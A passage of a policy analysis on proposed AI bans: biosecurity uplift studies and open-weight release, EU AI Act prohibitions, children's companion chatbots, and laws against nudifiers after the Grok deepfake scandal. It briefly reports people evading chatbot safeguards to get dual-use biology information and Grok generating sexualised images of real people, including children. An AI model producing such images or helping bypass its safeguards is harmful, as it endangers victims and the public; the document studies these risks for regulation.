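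In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based problems from eight sets of tests relevant to biosecurity, the longest of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with chatbots also outperformed experts on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and no AI. The chatbots often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the chatbots' safeguards.

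These results are compatible because choosing the right answer about a laboratory procedure and carrying it out are different skills. In five of the eight tests in the computer study, people selected answers from a list. Relying on such tests alone will probably overestimate the danger from a novice. The laboratory trial may understate the danger from someone with practical experience. Participants' chats in the trial also suggest that some failures came from wrong advice, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes.

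AI companies also classify the risk of their own models, and these classifications determine which safeguards they apply. Zhang and colleagues report that Anthropic's trials with novices showed notable uplift in planning how to acquire biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to place Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter category in its own safety policy. But the company is judging its own product, and Zhang and colleagues note that earlier uplift studies were extremely small, sometimes with only eight to ten people.

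Evidence from actual use is harder to interpret. Anthropic's September 2026 report covered five cases, found between December and August, in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons. Two involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent to study them. The company concluded that people linked to worrying states were doing substantial dual-use research and routinely evading its access controls, but it did not conclude that an attack with Claude's help was close. Bettelheim and Owens also report a survey of more than 100 national security experts, 70% of whom thought AI already meaningfully raised the risk of someone developing a biological weapon or would within two to three years. That figure combines people worried about existing models with people worried about future ones.

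### The case for banning open-weight release

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor for misuse or withdraw access, and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense warns in *The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) that no single measure can close the resulting gap. One proposed remedy is to ban developers from publishing the weights of general-purpose models above some level of biological capability. The ban would apply only to release, so the same model would remain legal if its developer kept the weights private.

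The argument for such a ban is based on expected harm, which is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. An engineered epidemic could kill millions of people. A capable model without safeguards raises the chance that an attempt to cause one succeeds, perhaps only slightly, and the extra risk lasts as long as anyone keeps a copy of the model. Because the harm would be so large, even a slight increase in its probability could outweigh the benefits of open release.

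The estimate of 1.42 from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues allows a rough calculation, though every other number is an assumption. Suppose one group a year tries to start an epidemic, has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success without AI, and would kill a million people if it succeeded. The expected number of deaths is 1 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 a year. If a model multiplies the chance of success by 1.42, expected deaths rise by 420 to 1,420 a year. Changing one assumption at a time gives very different answers.

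| Assumption | Change in expected deaths per year |
|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 420 more |
| Success multiplied by 2.62, the top of the trial's range | 1,620 more |
| Success multiplied by 0.74, the bottom of the range | 260 fewer |
| Chance of success without AI is 1 in 100,000 | About 4 more |
| The model also leads a second group to try each year | 1,840 more |

The calculation mostly shows how much the result depends on unmeasured numbers, especially how many people would try and how likely they are to succeed. Even the measured multiplier is only a rough guide, because it describes a typical laboratory task and not a whole attack. Hong and colleagues estimated a smaller multiplier of 1.32 for completing the three core tasks.

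A ban would also prevent only part of the added harm, because an attacker might trick a closed model into helping, or use an older open model or a foreign one. If these alternatives supplied three quarters of the uplift and the original assumptions otherwise held, the ban would prevent 105 expected deaths a year instead of 420. Supporters would have to weigh those deaths against the medical research and other benefits that the ban would delay.

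The argument about irreversibility is less affected by this uncertainty than any particular total is. A government can lift an unnecessary ban on release a year later, but it cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. This is a good reason to test a model before release, but it does not tell us how much risk should be enough to block one, since almost any new technology carries some small chance of an irreversible disaster.

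### Four objections to a release ban

**Physical obstacles remain.** More than nine in ten participants in the laboratory trial failed to complete the core tasks, whether or not they had a chatbot. They had a fully equipped laboratory, which an attacker would have to find or build, and they did not have to hide. This objection is strong for novices but weaker for trained biologists, who already have the practical skills. The obstacles may also shrink. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) argues that cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation, together with AI, are spreading capabilities once limited to state programmes.

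**Governments can instead require suppliers to screen orders for synthetic DNA.** Turning a digital design into a virus usually requires genetic material, which many laboratories order from specialised suppliers. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone who receives federal money for life sciences to buy synthetic DNA or RNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the letters of the genetic code), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. Researchers who breach the policy can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal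 grantees. What about everyone else?*.

Screening has unusually broad support. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) describes backing from both American parties and from industry, and similar efforts in Britain, the EU and New Zealand. Major US suppliers have endorsed a law that would cover the whole American market. Part of the appeal is that people can support screening without agreeing about AI, as the open letter in GEN points out, and without deciding which models are too dangerous to publish.

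Screening DNA synthesis is an incomplete substitute for control over models. The new US policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, although bipartisan bills in both houses of Congress could change that. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, welcomed the policy but considered parts of it vague and objected to the minimum length for screening. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that scientists can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that many older machines are already in use (王 (2026), *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of reporting by Science). The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense says AI-designed sequences can evade traditional screening, so better biological models could make screening less effective. The bill NTI wants would have officials test screening software against such sequences.

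**Open models help defence and research.** A hospital can run an open model on confidential patient records without sending them to a technology company. A laboratory can adapt the model to a local disease and repeat an experiment years later with the same weights. Researchers who depend on a closed model can lose access, as happened to the scientists whose accounts Anthropic closed. Supporters of a ban can reply that much of this work does not need a frontier model, and that a well-chosen threshold would still allow weaker models. But the threshold would have to rise or fall with new evidence, and an AI developer could not know in advance whether its next model would be legal.

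A conditional ban might preserve more of these benefits by letting developers publish a model if independent testers had tried and failed to restore its dangerous abilities by fine-tuning. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* lists filtering hazardous training data and "unlearning" (removing knowledge from a model after training) among its safeguards, but treats no single safeguard as sufficient. The experiment with Evo 2 is a reason for caution, because further training recovered some of what filtering had removed. A test would also need a pass mark, and the evidence on uplift is still too uncertain to support a precise one.

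A ban concentrates power. If only companies that keep their weights private may offer the strongest models, a few firms will decide who can use them and on what terms. Exemptions for approved laboratories would help, but officials would then choose the laboratories. This objection holds even if the biological risk is real, so supporters of a ban have to accept some concentration of power to reduce that risk.

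The dispute divides the AI industry. In July 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and 24 other companies signed a letter in favour of open weights (James, 2026, *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*). The signatories included server makers, cloud operators and venture funds, and none sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign, though that does not mean they want a ban. The pattern matches commercial interests. Chipmakers can gain when more companies run their own models, while sellers of closed models have to compete with models that customers can download free.

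### Open weights in US and Chinese policy

By mid-October 2026, the United States had not banned Chinese open-weight models or put their developers on the Entity List, its trade blacklist. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a narrower approach that combines limits on government purchases, technical defences by AI companies and support for American competitors. In November, officials were considering a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026), a Reuters report, gives the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Qwen, a model from China's Alibaba. Officials wanted to discourage such use without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing.

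American open-weight models face even less pressure. The White House left them out of its August testing framework, although officials could add them later if their abilities advance sharply. The administration's list of 15 technologies critical to national security also omits open-weight AI, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). None of the measures aimed at Chinese models would stop an American company from publishing a model with dangerous biological abilities.

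China's government has encouraged open release, including by backing open-source AI communities in the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, and Chinese companies have released powerful models that anyone can download. The US government has limited means of stopping them. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still reduce the risks, but only at certain chokepoints. If only the United States banned open release, an attacker could still download a Chinese model, so the ban would reduce the risk only to the extent that American open models would have been more useful to the attacker.

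## Social scoring, emotion recognition and companion chatbots for children

The European Union's first AI bans cover much more ordinary software than the highly capable models that might pose biological risks. They apply to uses such as matching faces in a crowd or guessing a worker's mood from her voice. Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025, and in 2026 the EU added two more, which cover AI that generates sexual abuse images and fake nudes. In the United States, legislators want to keep children away from companion chatbots, which companies already sell.

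*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (García Majado, 2025) describes the prohibited practices as those that nobody can use without risking the EU's fundamental rights and values. Yet most of them closely resemble practices that remain legal. Many of the examples below come from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which do not bind the courts.

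| Prohibited practice | Example of a breach | Similar use that Article 5 allows |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulating or deceiving people in a way likely to cause significant harm | A chatbot tricks a patient into giving up essential medicine | An advertisement persuades people openly |
| Exploiting age, disability or poverty in a way likely to cause significant harm | A talking toy dares small children to try dangerous stunts | A game coaxes children into one more round, with no significant harm likely |
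| Social scoring | A city withdraws benefits from residents who return library books late | A lender scores applicants on their income and expenses |
| Predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime | Software flags a man as a likely burglar because of his age and address | Software predicts which streets will have burglaries |
| Collecting faces indiscriminately for a recognition database | A company copies photos from all over the internet to build a face search engine | A company copies photos to train a generator of fictitious faces |
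| Inferring emotions at work or in education | A call centre tracks its employees' anger | The call centre tracks its customers' anger |
| Inferring race, religion, politics, union membership or sexuality from people's bodies | Software guesses people's religion from their faces | A hospital sorts images by skin colour to help diagnose cancer |
| Identifying people live in public places for the police | Police scan a shopping street for a shoplifter | Police search for a kidnapped child, if national law permits it |

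The AI Act bans social scoring if the score leads to bad treatment that is out of proportion to the person's behaviour, or that is based on data from an unrelated part of life. A tax office may use income and property to choose which returns to inspect, but the European Commission would object if the software also considered taxpayers' social habits. Several of the Commission's examples resemble real European programmes, and existing law stopped two such programmes before the AI Act existed. A Dutch court ruled a government risk-scoring system unlawful in 2020, and Poland abandoned a system for profiling unemployed people after losing a constitutional challenge.

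### Selling, supplying and using

Article 5 applies when someone places a system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it. Placing a system on the market means making it available there for the first time as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, including use by the organisation that built it. A company could therefore develop a social scoring system without breaking the law until it sold the system or began to score people. The rule on live facial recognition forbids only its use, so a manufacturer may sell the equipment if it follows the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, which require risk management, documentation and human oversight.

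The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, as well as systems made solely for scientific research. A psychologist may therefore study how people respond to subliminal messages written by AI. A city that tries out live facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival is not exempt, because the Act has separate rules for testing in real-world conditions.

*EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (Wernick and Meding, 2026) argues that researchers may lose their research exemption under the Act by publishing their work. Leading AI conferences encourage scientists to post their code and models online, and even a free download can count as making a system available on the market. The Act's exemption for open-source software doesn't cover prohibited practices. It is unclear how many researchers this affects, because a release counts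 only if it is part of a "commercial activity", a term Wernick and Meding consider ambiguous.

A breach can bring a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €1 billion could be fined up to €70 million. The Act also forbids national authorities to engage in these practices, but each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, which weakens rules aimed largely at police forces and welfare offices.

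National market surveillance authorities enforce the bans as part of the EU's product safety system. Countries had until 2 August 2025, six months after the bans took effect, to appoint them. The authorities can investigate on their own initiative or after a complaint, which anyone with grounds to suspect a breach may file. But complaints depend on someone noticing a possible breach, and an employee who sees a camera above her desk may not know that software is rating her mood.

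The number of fines would be a poor measure of the bans' effect, because companies may drop a product before launch and other laws already cover some of the same conduct. For example, the European Commission considers indiscriminate face scraping unlawful under data protection law, so a regulator could stop it without using Article 5.

*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that Article 5 is a poor model for banning more dangerous AI because the Act permits development, relies on fines that companies can write off as a business cost, and takes effect only after a deployed system has done measurable harm. The last objection is overstated, because a seller can breach most of the bans before anyone has used the product, and a social scoring system needs only to be capable of causing the bad treatment to be banned. The Act does permit development, which would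 matter for any system that could be dangerous while still in the laboratory.

### Emotion recognition at work

The Act's preamble gives two main reasons for banning emotion recognition at work and in education. The first is that the science is doubtful, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. The second is that workers and students are in a weak position to refuse.

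The ban covers emotions inferred from biometric data, such as a person's face, voice, posture or typing rhythm. Under the European Commission's reading, software may record that a television presenter is smiling but may not infer that she is happy. Software that judges the mood of an article from its wording is not banned, because text is not biometric data. An alarm that detects a drowsy driver is not banned either, because fatigue is a physical state, not an emotion. The Commission reads "workplace" broadly enough to include job interviews, volunteering and video calls.

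The exception for medical reasons would allow a device that helps an autistic employee understand colleagues' emotions, but would not let an employer screen staff for burnout or depression. The safety exception covers threats to life and health, but not theft or fraud. An employer could monitor the stress of someone handling dangerous chemicals if high stress created a specific danger, but could not use the readings to assess that person's performance.

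Burnout screening is probably the best example of a well-meant practice that the ban covers. An employer might want to offer help before an employee collapses, but the employee might not want her manager to know and may find it hard to refuse. Better technology could resolve the scientific objection, but it would not reduce the manager's power over her.

The rules for customers suggest that the imbalance of power was the deciding reason for the ban. A supermarket may not use cameras to track whether its cashiers are happy, but it may use them to look for customers who seem about to commit a robbery, as long as it does not track employees and has sufficient safeguards. If doubtful science were enough to justify a ban, the ban would cover customers too. Emotion recognition outside work and education falls under the high-risk rules, and data protection law still applies.

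### Live facial recognition by police

The police ban applies only to live, remote identification in places open to the public. Police may still search recorded footage after a concert to identify an attacker, subject to other safeguards. The ban doesn't cover passport gates, where travellers knowingly present their faces, or shops that look for thieves on their own behalf. It also doesn't cover national intelligence agencies, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for national security.

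Police may use live identification for three purposes, and only where it is strictly necessary:

- to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
- to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in the Act, such as murder or drug trafficking, if the maximum sentence is at least four years

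The police can use these exceptions only if their country has passed a law allowing it. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a judge or an independent authority for each use. In an emergency, they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu. If the request is refused, they must stop at once and delete the data.

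The European Commission illustrates the limits with a city festival. Police are not allowed to scan everyone at the entrances to look for anyone on a general list of wanted people. They may be able to use the same cameras to find one man wanted for drug trafficking, if they have his photograph and reason to believe he will be there. The system has to scan festival-goers' faces in both cases, so they might not notice any difference.

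An absolute ban would forbid the police to use a tool that might save a kidnapped child. The main difficulty with exceptions for such cases is that a search for one person still scans everyone who passes the cameras. A camera network built for these emergencies can also discourage people from attending a protest, even when the police have switched off the identification software.

The European Parliament voted in June 2023 for a ban on live facial recognition in public places, without exceptions for the police. National governments wanted exceptions, and negotiators agreed on a compromise that December. Under the compromise, each country may authorise all three exceptions, some of them or none. Ireland and Denmark also have opt-outs from parts of EU justice policy, so they can decide not to apply the ban in full.

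Other critics object to how the EU chose its list. Fry argues that officials who rank AI systems by risk are also judging whose interests matter most, and that this method tends to exclude marginalised groups. The guidelines give her argument some support. Under them, a city may not punish residents for late library books, but authorities deciding on a refugee's resettlement may consider how well the refugee followed camp rules, if the resulting treatment is justified and proportionate. Wernick and Meding worry instead that the law covers too much, but they propose clearer research exemptions, which would leave the list unchanged.

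### Companion chatbots for children

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or confidant. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports on Cynthia Montoya, a mother in Colorado whose daughter began using AI chatbots at 13 and died by suicide within a year. In Europe, the ban on exploiting people's age would apply to a companion chatbot likely to cause a child significant harm. Some American bills would keep children away from all companion chatbots, whether or not a particular one was dangerous.

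The best-known federal proposal is the *GUARD Act*, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in October 2025. It would forbid companies to offer AI companions to anyone under 18, and require them to verify chatbot users' ages and disclose that the chatbots are not human. The original bill defined a companion as a chatbot that gives human-like responses and is designed to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or therapy.

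The definition is hard to get right because a general-purpose chatbot can do all of this too. A child can ask a homework assistant to pretend to be her best friend. A law that covers only products designed for companionship would still allow that conversation, while a law that covers every chatbot capable of playing a friend would also take away her homework help. EFF, a US digital rights group, warned that the original wording was so ambiguous that cautious companies would block young people from other tools. It considers the revised definition narrower but still unclear in borderline cases.

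The age check affects adults even more directly, because a company can't exclude children without finding out who is an adult. Asking for a date of birth isn't enough, since children can lie. The revised bill allows more methods than the original, including financial records and accounts with an age-verified app store. But EFF points out that these are still tied to a person's real identity, and that millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank. Some people will also avoid a chatbot if they have to identify themselves before asking it about an illness or a political question. EFF's *Tell Congress*, an appeal to voters, argues that the bill would chill online speech.

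Even a good age check would make many mistakes. If a chatbot had 10 million adult users and the check wrongly classed 1% of them as children, the company would have to shut 100,000 adults out of any companion features. The original bill had no appeal process for such errors and no way for parents to consent on a child's behalf.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, Ambrose (2026) rejects both blanket bans and age verification as ineffective methods borrowed from social media policy. She prefers parental controls, transparency and safeguards against documented harms. Parental controls avoid the need for a complete ban, but they help least when parents do not know what their child is using.

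The GUARD Act has support from both parties. The cosponsors listed in the bill's 2026 text include the conservative Republicans Tom Cotton and Mike Lee and the Democrats Chris Murphy and Peter Welch. The Senate Judiciary Committee sent this revised text to the full Senate on 11 May 2026, and House members have introduced their own version of the bill.

However, many politicians who want to protect children from chatbots have proposed alternatives to a ban. Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026) describes a bill from John Curtis, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, that would set federal rules on safety, privacy and parental control. A third bipartisan bill would require parental safeguards and prohibit chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted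 introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). The GUARD Act instead restricts which chatbots a child may use.

The two houses of Congress have also moved in different directions. The House overwhelmingly passed a children's online safety package in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). In August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved four bills, which would make AI companies offer "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use of chatbots, according to Birnbaum (2026), in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*. The House package lacks the Senate's legal duty for technology companies to take reasonable care to prevent harm to minors, and several senators called the package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids'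 Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

States have moved ahead of Congress. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a bill that bars companies from offering companion chatbots to anyone under 18, with fines of up to $25,000 per violation. Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reported that the vote was unanimous. By August, state legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot safety bills, according to Ambrose, who fears a patchwork of rules that would complicate compliance without protecting children.

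Technology companies are trying to influence the definitions in these state bills. McQue reports that Google has helped write chatbot safety laws while seeking wording that would exempt some of its key products. If a state banned companion apps but exempted general-purpose assistants, a child who lost access to her companion app could ask an assistant to act as her companion instead.

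## Generators of sexual abuse images and fake nudes

Programs that make sexual images of children or undress people in photographs may be the best candidates for an uncontroversial ban, and few people defend them in public. But many of the AI systems that can make such images can also do many other things, which makes a ban difficult.

A nudifier is an app or website that turns an ordinary photo into a fake nude. Nudifiers first became popular in 2017, according to Batista Cabanas (2026), in *Can the EU stop 'nudification' apps?*. The software works out the shape of the clothed body and draws a naked one in its place. Newer versions use diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures and also power ordinary image generators. According to Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, some sites offer the first few images free to anyone with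 an email address, and even children can use them.

### How the Grok scandal led governments to act

The biggest public outcry concerned Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI develops and that is part of his social network X. In early 2026, Grok users produced vast numbers of sexualised images of real people, including children. xAI had added an image generator the year before, with a "spicy mode" for adult content. After the outcry, it limited image generation to paying users, which critics thought inadequate, as Ng and Tarigan reported in *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). X blamed its users for the prompts they had typed, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*.

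Indonesia temporarily blocked Grok on 10 January. RSIS (2026), a Singapore research school, calls this the first direct state intervention against the chatbot. Malaysia, which had already demanded stronger safeguards in notices to X and xAI, followed a day later. The Philippines joined them within a week and wanted the capability removed from Grok, according to Venzon's *Philippines joins Malaysia and Indonesia in blocking Grok*.

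These blocks cut people off from a whole chatbot to stop one of its functions, but they were conditional from the start. Malaysia promised to restore access once effective safeguards were in place, and did so about a week before Indonesia, according to Marketing-Interactive. Arab News' *Indonesia says it will restore access to Musk’s Grok chatbot* reported that Indonesia restored access "conditionally" after X committed in writing to preventing misuse, and threatened another suspension if it found violations. Under these terms, a general image generator can stay on the market if its owner prevents misuse.

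Governments that blocked Grok may have done so for different reasons. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, called nonconsensual sexual deepfakes a serious violation of human rights and dignity. But Indonesia and Malaysia also restrict all online pornography, as Ang notes in *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (2026). A government that objects to all pornography and one that objects only to nonconsensual images can both block Grok but disagree about whether adults may generate explicit images of themselves.

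Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of X's qualifying global revenue. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, promised to make it a crime for companies to supply tools for creating nude images without consent. Musk called the British government "fascist" and accused it of trying to stifle free speech.

### Two new EU prohibitions

EU law had dealt with sexual deepfakes only indirectly, as breaches of privacy or transparency rules. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who helped lead its work on the new law, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law". Victims usually had to find the images themselves and ask for their removal.

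Politicians are among those victims. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched for the names of all 720 MEPs on 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material. They linked 50 MEPs to such material, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. Manipulated sexual images of eight of the 50, all women, were live online. Another 22 appeared on pages that put a link to a nudifier next to their biography or portrait, and others appeared only in leftover search results.

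MEPs added the ban to the Digital Omnibus, a package meant mainly to simplify and delay parts of the AI Act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) puts two new practices on the list in Article 5, with the same maximum fines as the older prohibitions:

- AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent
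- AI systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material, unless national law recognises a right to do so, for example in a criminal investigation

Both have applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms.

Consent must be freely given and informed, and it must cover the generation itself. Someone who posed nude for a photographer has not thereby agreed to an AI version. An image is "realistic" if the person looks lifelike, whatever the setting, so a lifelike nude of a senator on Mars would count but a cartoon of her would not. The ban also excludes nudes of people who do not exist and minor edits to an existing intimate picture, such as brightening the background.

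Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban therefore does not apply to a fake picture of an adult in a bikini if the bikini covers those parts and the picture shows no sexual activity. Ng and Tarigan mention women in bikinis among the images that drew criticism of Grok, so some of those images fall outside the ban.

### What the votes show

The ban had overwhelming support in its early stages. Parliament's two lead committees approved the package on 18 March by 101 votes to 9, with 8 abstentions (Agence Europe, *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted*). The full Parliament then backed it by 569 to 45, with 23 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*).

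Support was lower for the final text that Parliament and national governments negotiated. MEPs passed it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. National governments adopted the law on 29 June.

Neither figure measures support for the ban alone, because MEPs were voting on the whole package. The same law postponed the rules on stand-alone high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and those on AI in regulated products until August 2028. *AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reports that the right-wing Patriots for Europe refused to support the final compromise and that French liberals and socialists largely abstained. The March and June texts both contained a nudifier ban, so its presence cannot explain the fall in support.

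Even opponents of the package accepted the need to deal with the images. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper from European digital rights groups, Amnesty International and others, asked MEPs to reject the whole law, yet called these harms "real and severe". The Irish government supported a prohibition but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, according to comments published by the Council of the EU (2026).

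### An absolute ban for apps and a conditional one for general models

The main difficulty in drafting the ban was that two kinds of product can make the same picture. Some websites openly advertise undressing. A general image generator may never mention nudity, but it can often draw a naked body because its model has learned what bodies look like. Banning every system able to make a fake nude would remove ordinary image generators from the market, while banning only purpose-built apps would not have covered Grok.

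The EU therefore wrote two tests for companies that sell or supply an AI system. Under the first, a system is banned if its intended purpose is to make the forbidden material, even if it has filters for the worst requests. Under the second, which covers all other systems, a company breaks the law if forbidden images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of its system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

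The first test works like the purpose test in the Biological Weapons Convention, and the second is a conditional capability prohibition. Companies may still develop the technical ability, as under the older Article 5 bans. Organisations that use an AI system break the law only if their purpose is to make the forbidden material, so generating a nude by accident is not a breach.

| Situation | Probable result under the 2026 rules |
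|---|---|
| A website undresses anyone in an uploaded photo once the user ticks a consent box | Breach, because the uploader's tick does not show that the person in the photo agreed |
| A general image generator makes realistic nudes of named actresses on request | Breach until the company adds adequate safeguards |
| The generator refuses, but one user finds an elaborate way round its filters | No breach by the company if the safeguards were adequate and it deals with the gap |
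| Someone strips the safeguards from an open-weight model and sells access to the result | Breach by the person who altered and sold it |
| A shop's app shows a customer in a new coat | No breach |
| A hospital simulates the result of breast surgery with the patient's explicit consent | No breach |

Even the ban on purpose-built tools has a narrow exception for images of consenting adults. A service could lawfully let a performer generate nudes of herself if it had a reliable way to collect and prove her consent. There is no such exception for sexual images of children.

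For general models, the law lists examples of safeguards but does not require a particular set. Companies can remove harmful pictures from the training data, train the model to refuse, or filter prompts and finished images. They can also detect abusive accounts and respond to reports. The safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood.

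Nobody has put a number on "sufficiently". Suppose users send a generator 100 million requests a month, and one in 10,000 asks for a nude of a real person who has not agreed. Safeguards that stop 99% of those 10,000 attempts would let through 100 images a month, and safeguards that stop 99.9% would let through 10. Regulators and courts will have to decide whether either result is good enough. Because the law refers to the state of the art, the standard should rise as filters improve, which helps victims but makes it harder for a company to know that it has done enough. Koever notes that people can already get round the blocks that OpenAI and Google use.

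Open-weight models are harder still, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. Koever explains that anyone who deliberately alters such a model, for instance by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the altered system as if it were a new one. The original developer must take corrective steps that are reasonable given how it released the model.

### British and American law

Britain has targeted the tools themselves, even when nobody sells or uses them. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an AI tool designed to produce sexual images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The offence covers only tools made or adapted for that purpose, so it does not apply to owning an ordinary image generator. Someone who fine-tuned that generator to produce abuse images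 would commit the offence even before generating any.

A possession offence makes safety testing difficult because a company has to try generating such images to find out whether its model can produce them, and a successful test creates an illegal image. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection groups, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models under strict conditions. EU law also allows for testing child abuse safeguards, but it relies on whatever defence each country's law provides.

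Ministers later used the same bill to require platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours. By October 2026, Shultz and colleagues listed this British rule among newly enacted laws. British offences often take effect only on a later date set by ministers, so prosecutions cannot always begin as soon as a law is enacted. For nudifiers that target adults, Digital Watch reported that the government was "legislating against nudification tools", as Kendall had promised. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures against the spread of illegal intimate images and deepfakes.

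US federal law concentrates on publication. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The House of Representatives passed the act by 409 votes to 2, a wider margin than any of the European votes. But the act is narrower than the European measures, because a nudifier company can comply if it publishes nothing itself.

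Free speech law is one reason for American caution. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a federal ban on sexual images that appeared to show children, because it covered images that were neither obscene nor made using real children. Congress responded in 2003 with a narrower law on obscene images. An American ban on image generators would have to allow for the lawful images they can also make.

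| What someone does | EU's AI Act | British tool offence | US Take It Down Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a generator of child abuse images and keeps it at home, unused | No breach | Crime | No breach |
| Sells that generator | Breach | Crime | No breach |
| Sells an app that undresses adults without their consent | Breach | Not covered | No breach |
| Posts a fake nude of a former partner | No breach | Not covered | Crime |

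Other laws fill many of these gaps. For example, all three jurisdictions punish people who share sexual images of real children. The table shows only how far each approach extends beyond the images to the programs that make them. McNamara described the EU's approach as "stopping it at source" (quoted in Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The American approach doesn't restrict the programs but tries to limit how far an image spreads, which does little for someone whose classmates share it before she knows it exists.

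### The first days of enforcement

On the morning the EU ban took effect, people in Germany and Italy could still open nine of the ten most-visited nudifier websites, according to *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published by Indicator, an outlet that investigates digital deception. Austria's Green party credits the analysis jointly to Indicator and the German think tank Agora Digitale Transformation (Grüne, 2026). Green MEPs commissioned the research, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026).

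The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide. Their main response to the law seemed to be checkboxes and pop-up warnings that asked users to confirm consent. The researchers uploaded a lifelike AI-generated picture to ten of the sites, and none rejected it because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free.

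The researchers used an invented person to avoid abusing a real one, so the test did not produce an image that the EU bans. They found no sign of a working check, but the test cannot prove what a site would do with a photo of a real person. Regulators will face the same problem. Mantzarlis suggests that they will need either full access to how nudifiers process photos or legal protection for testing with real images donated for the purpose.

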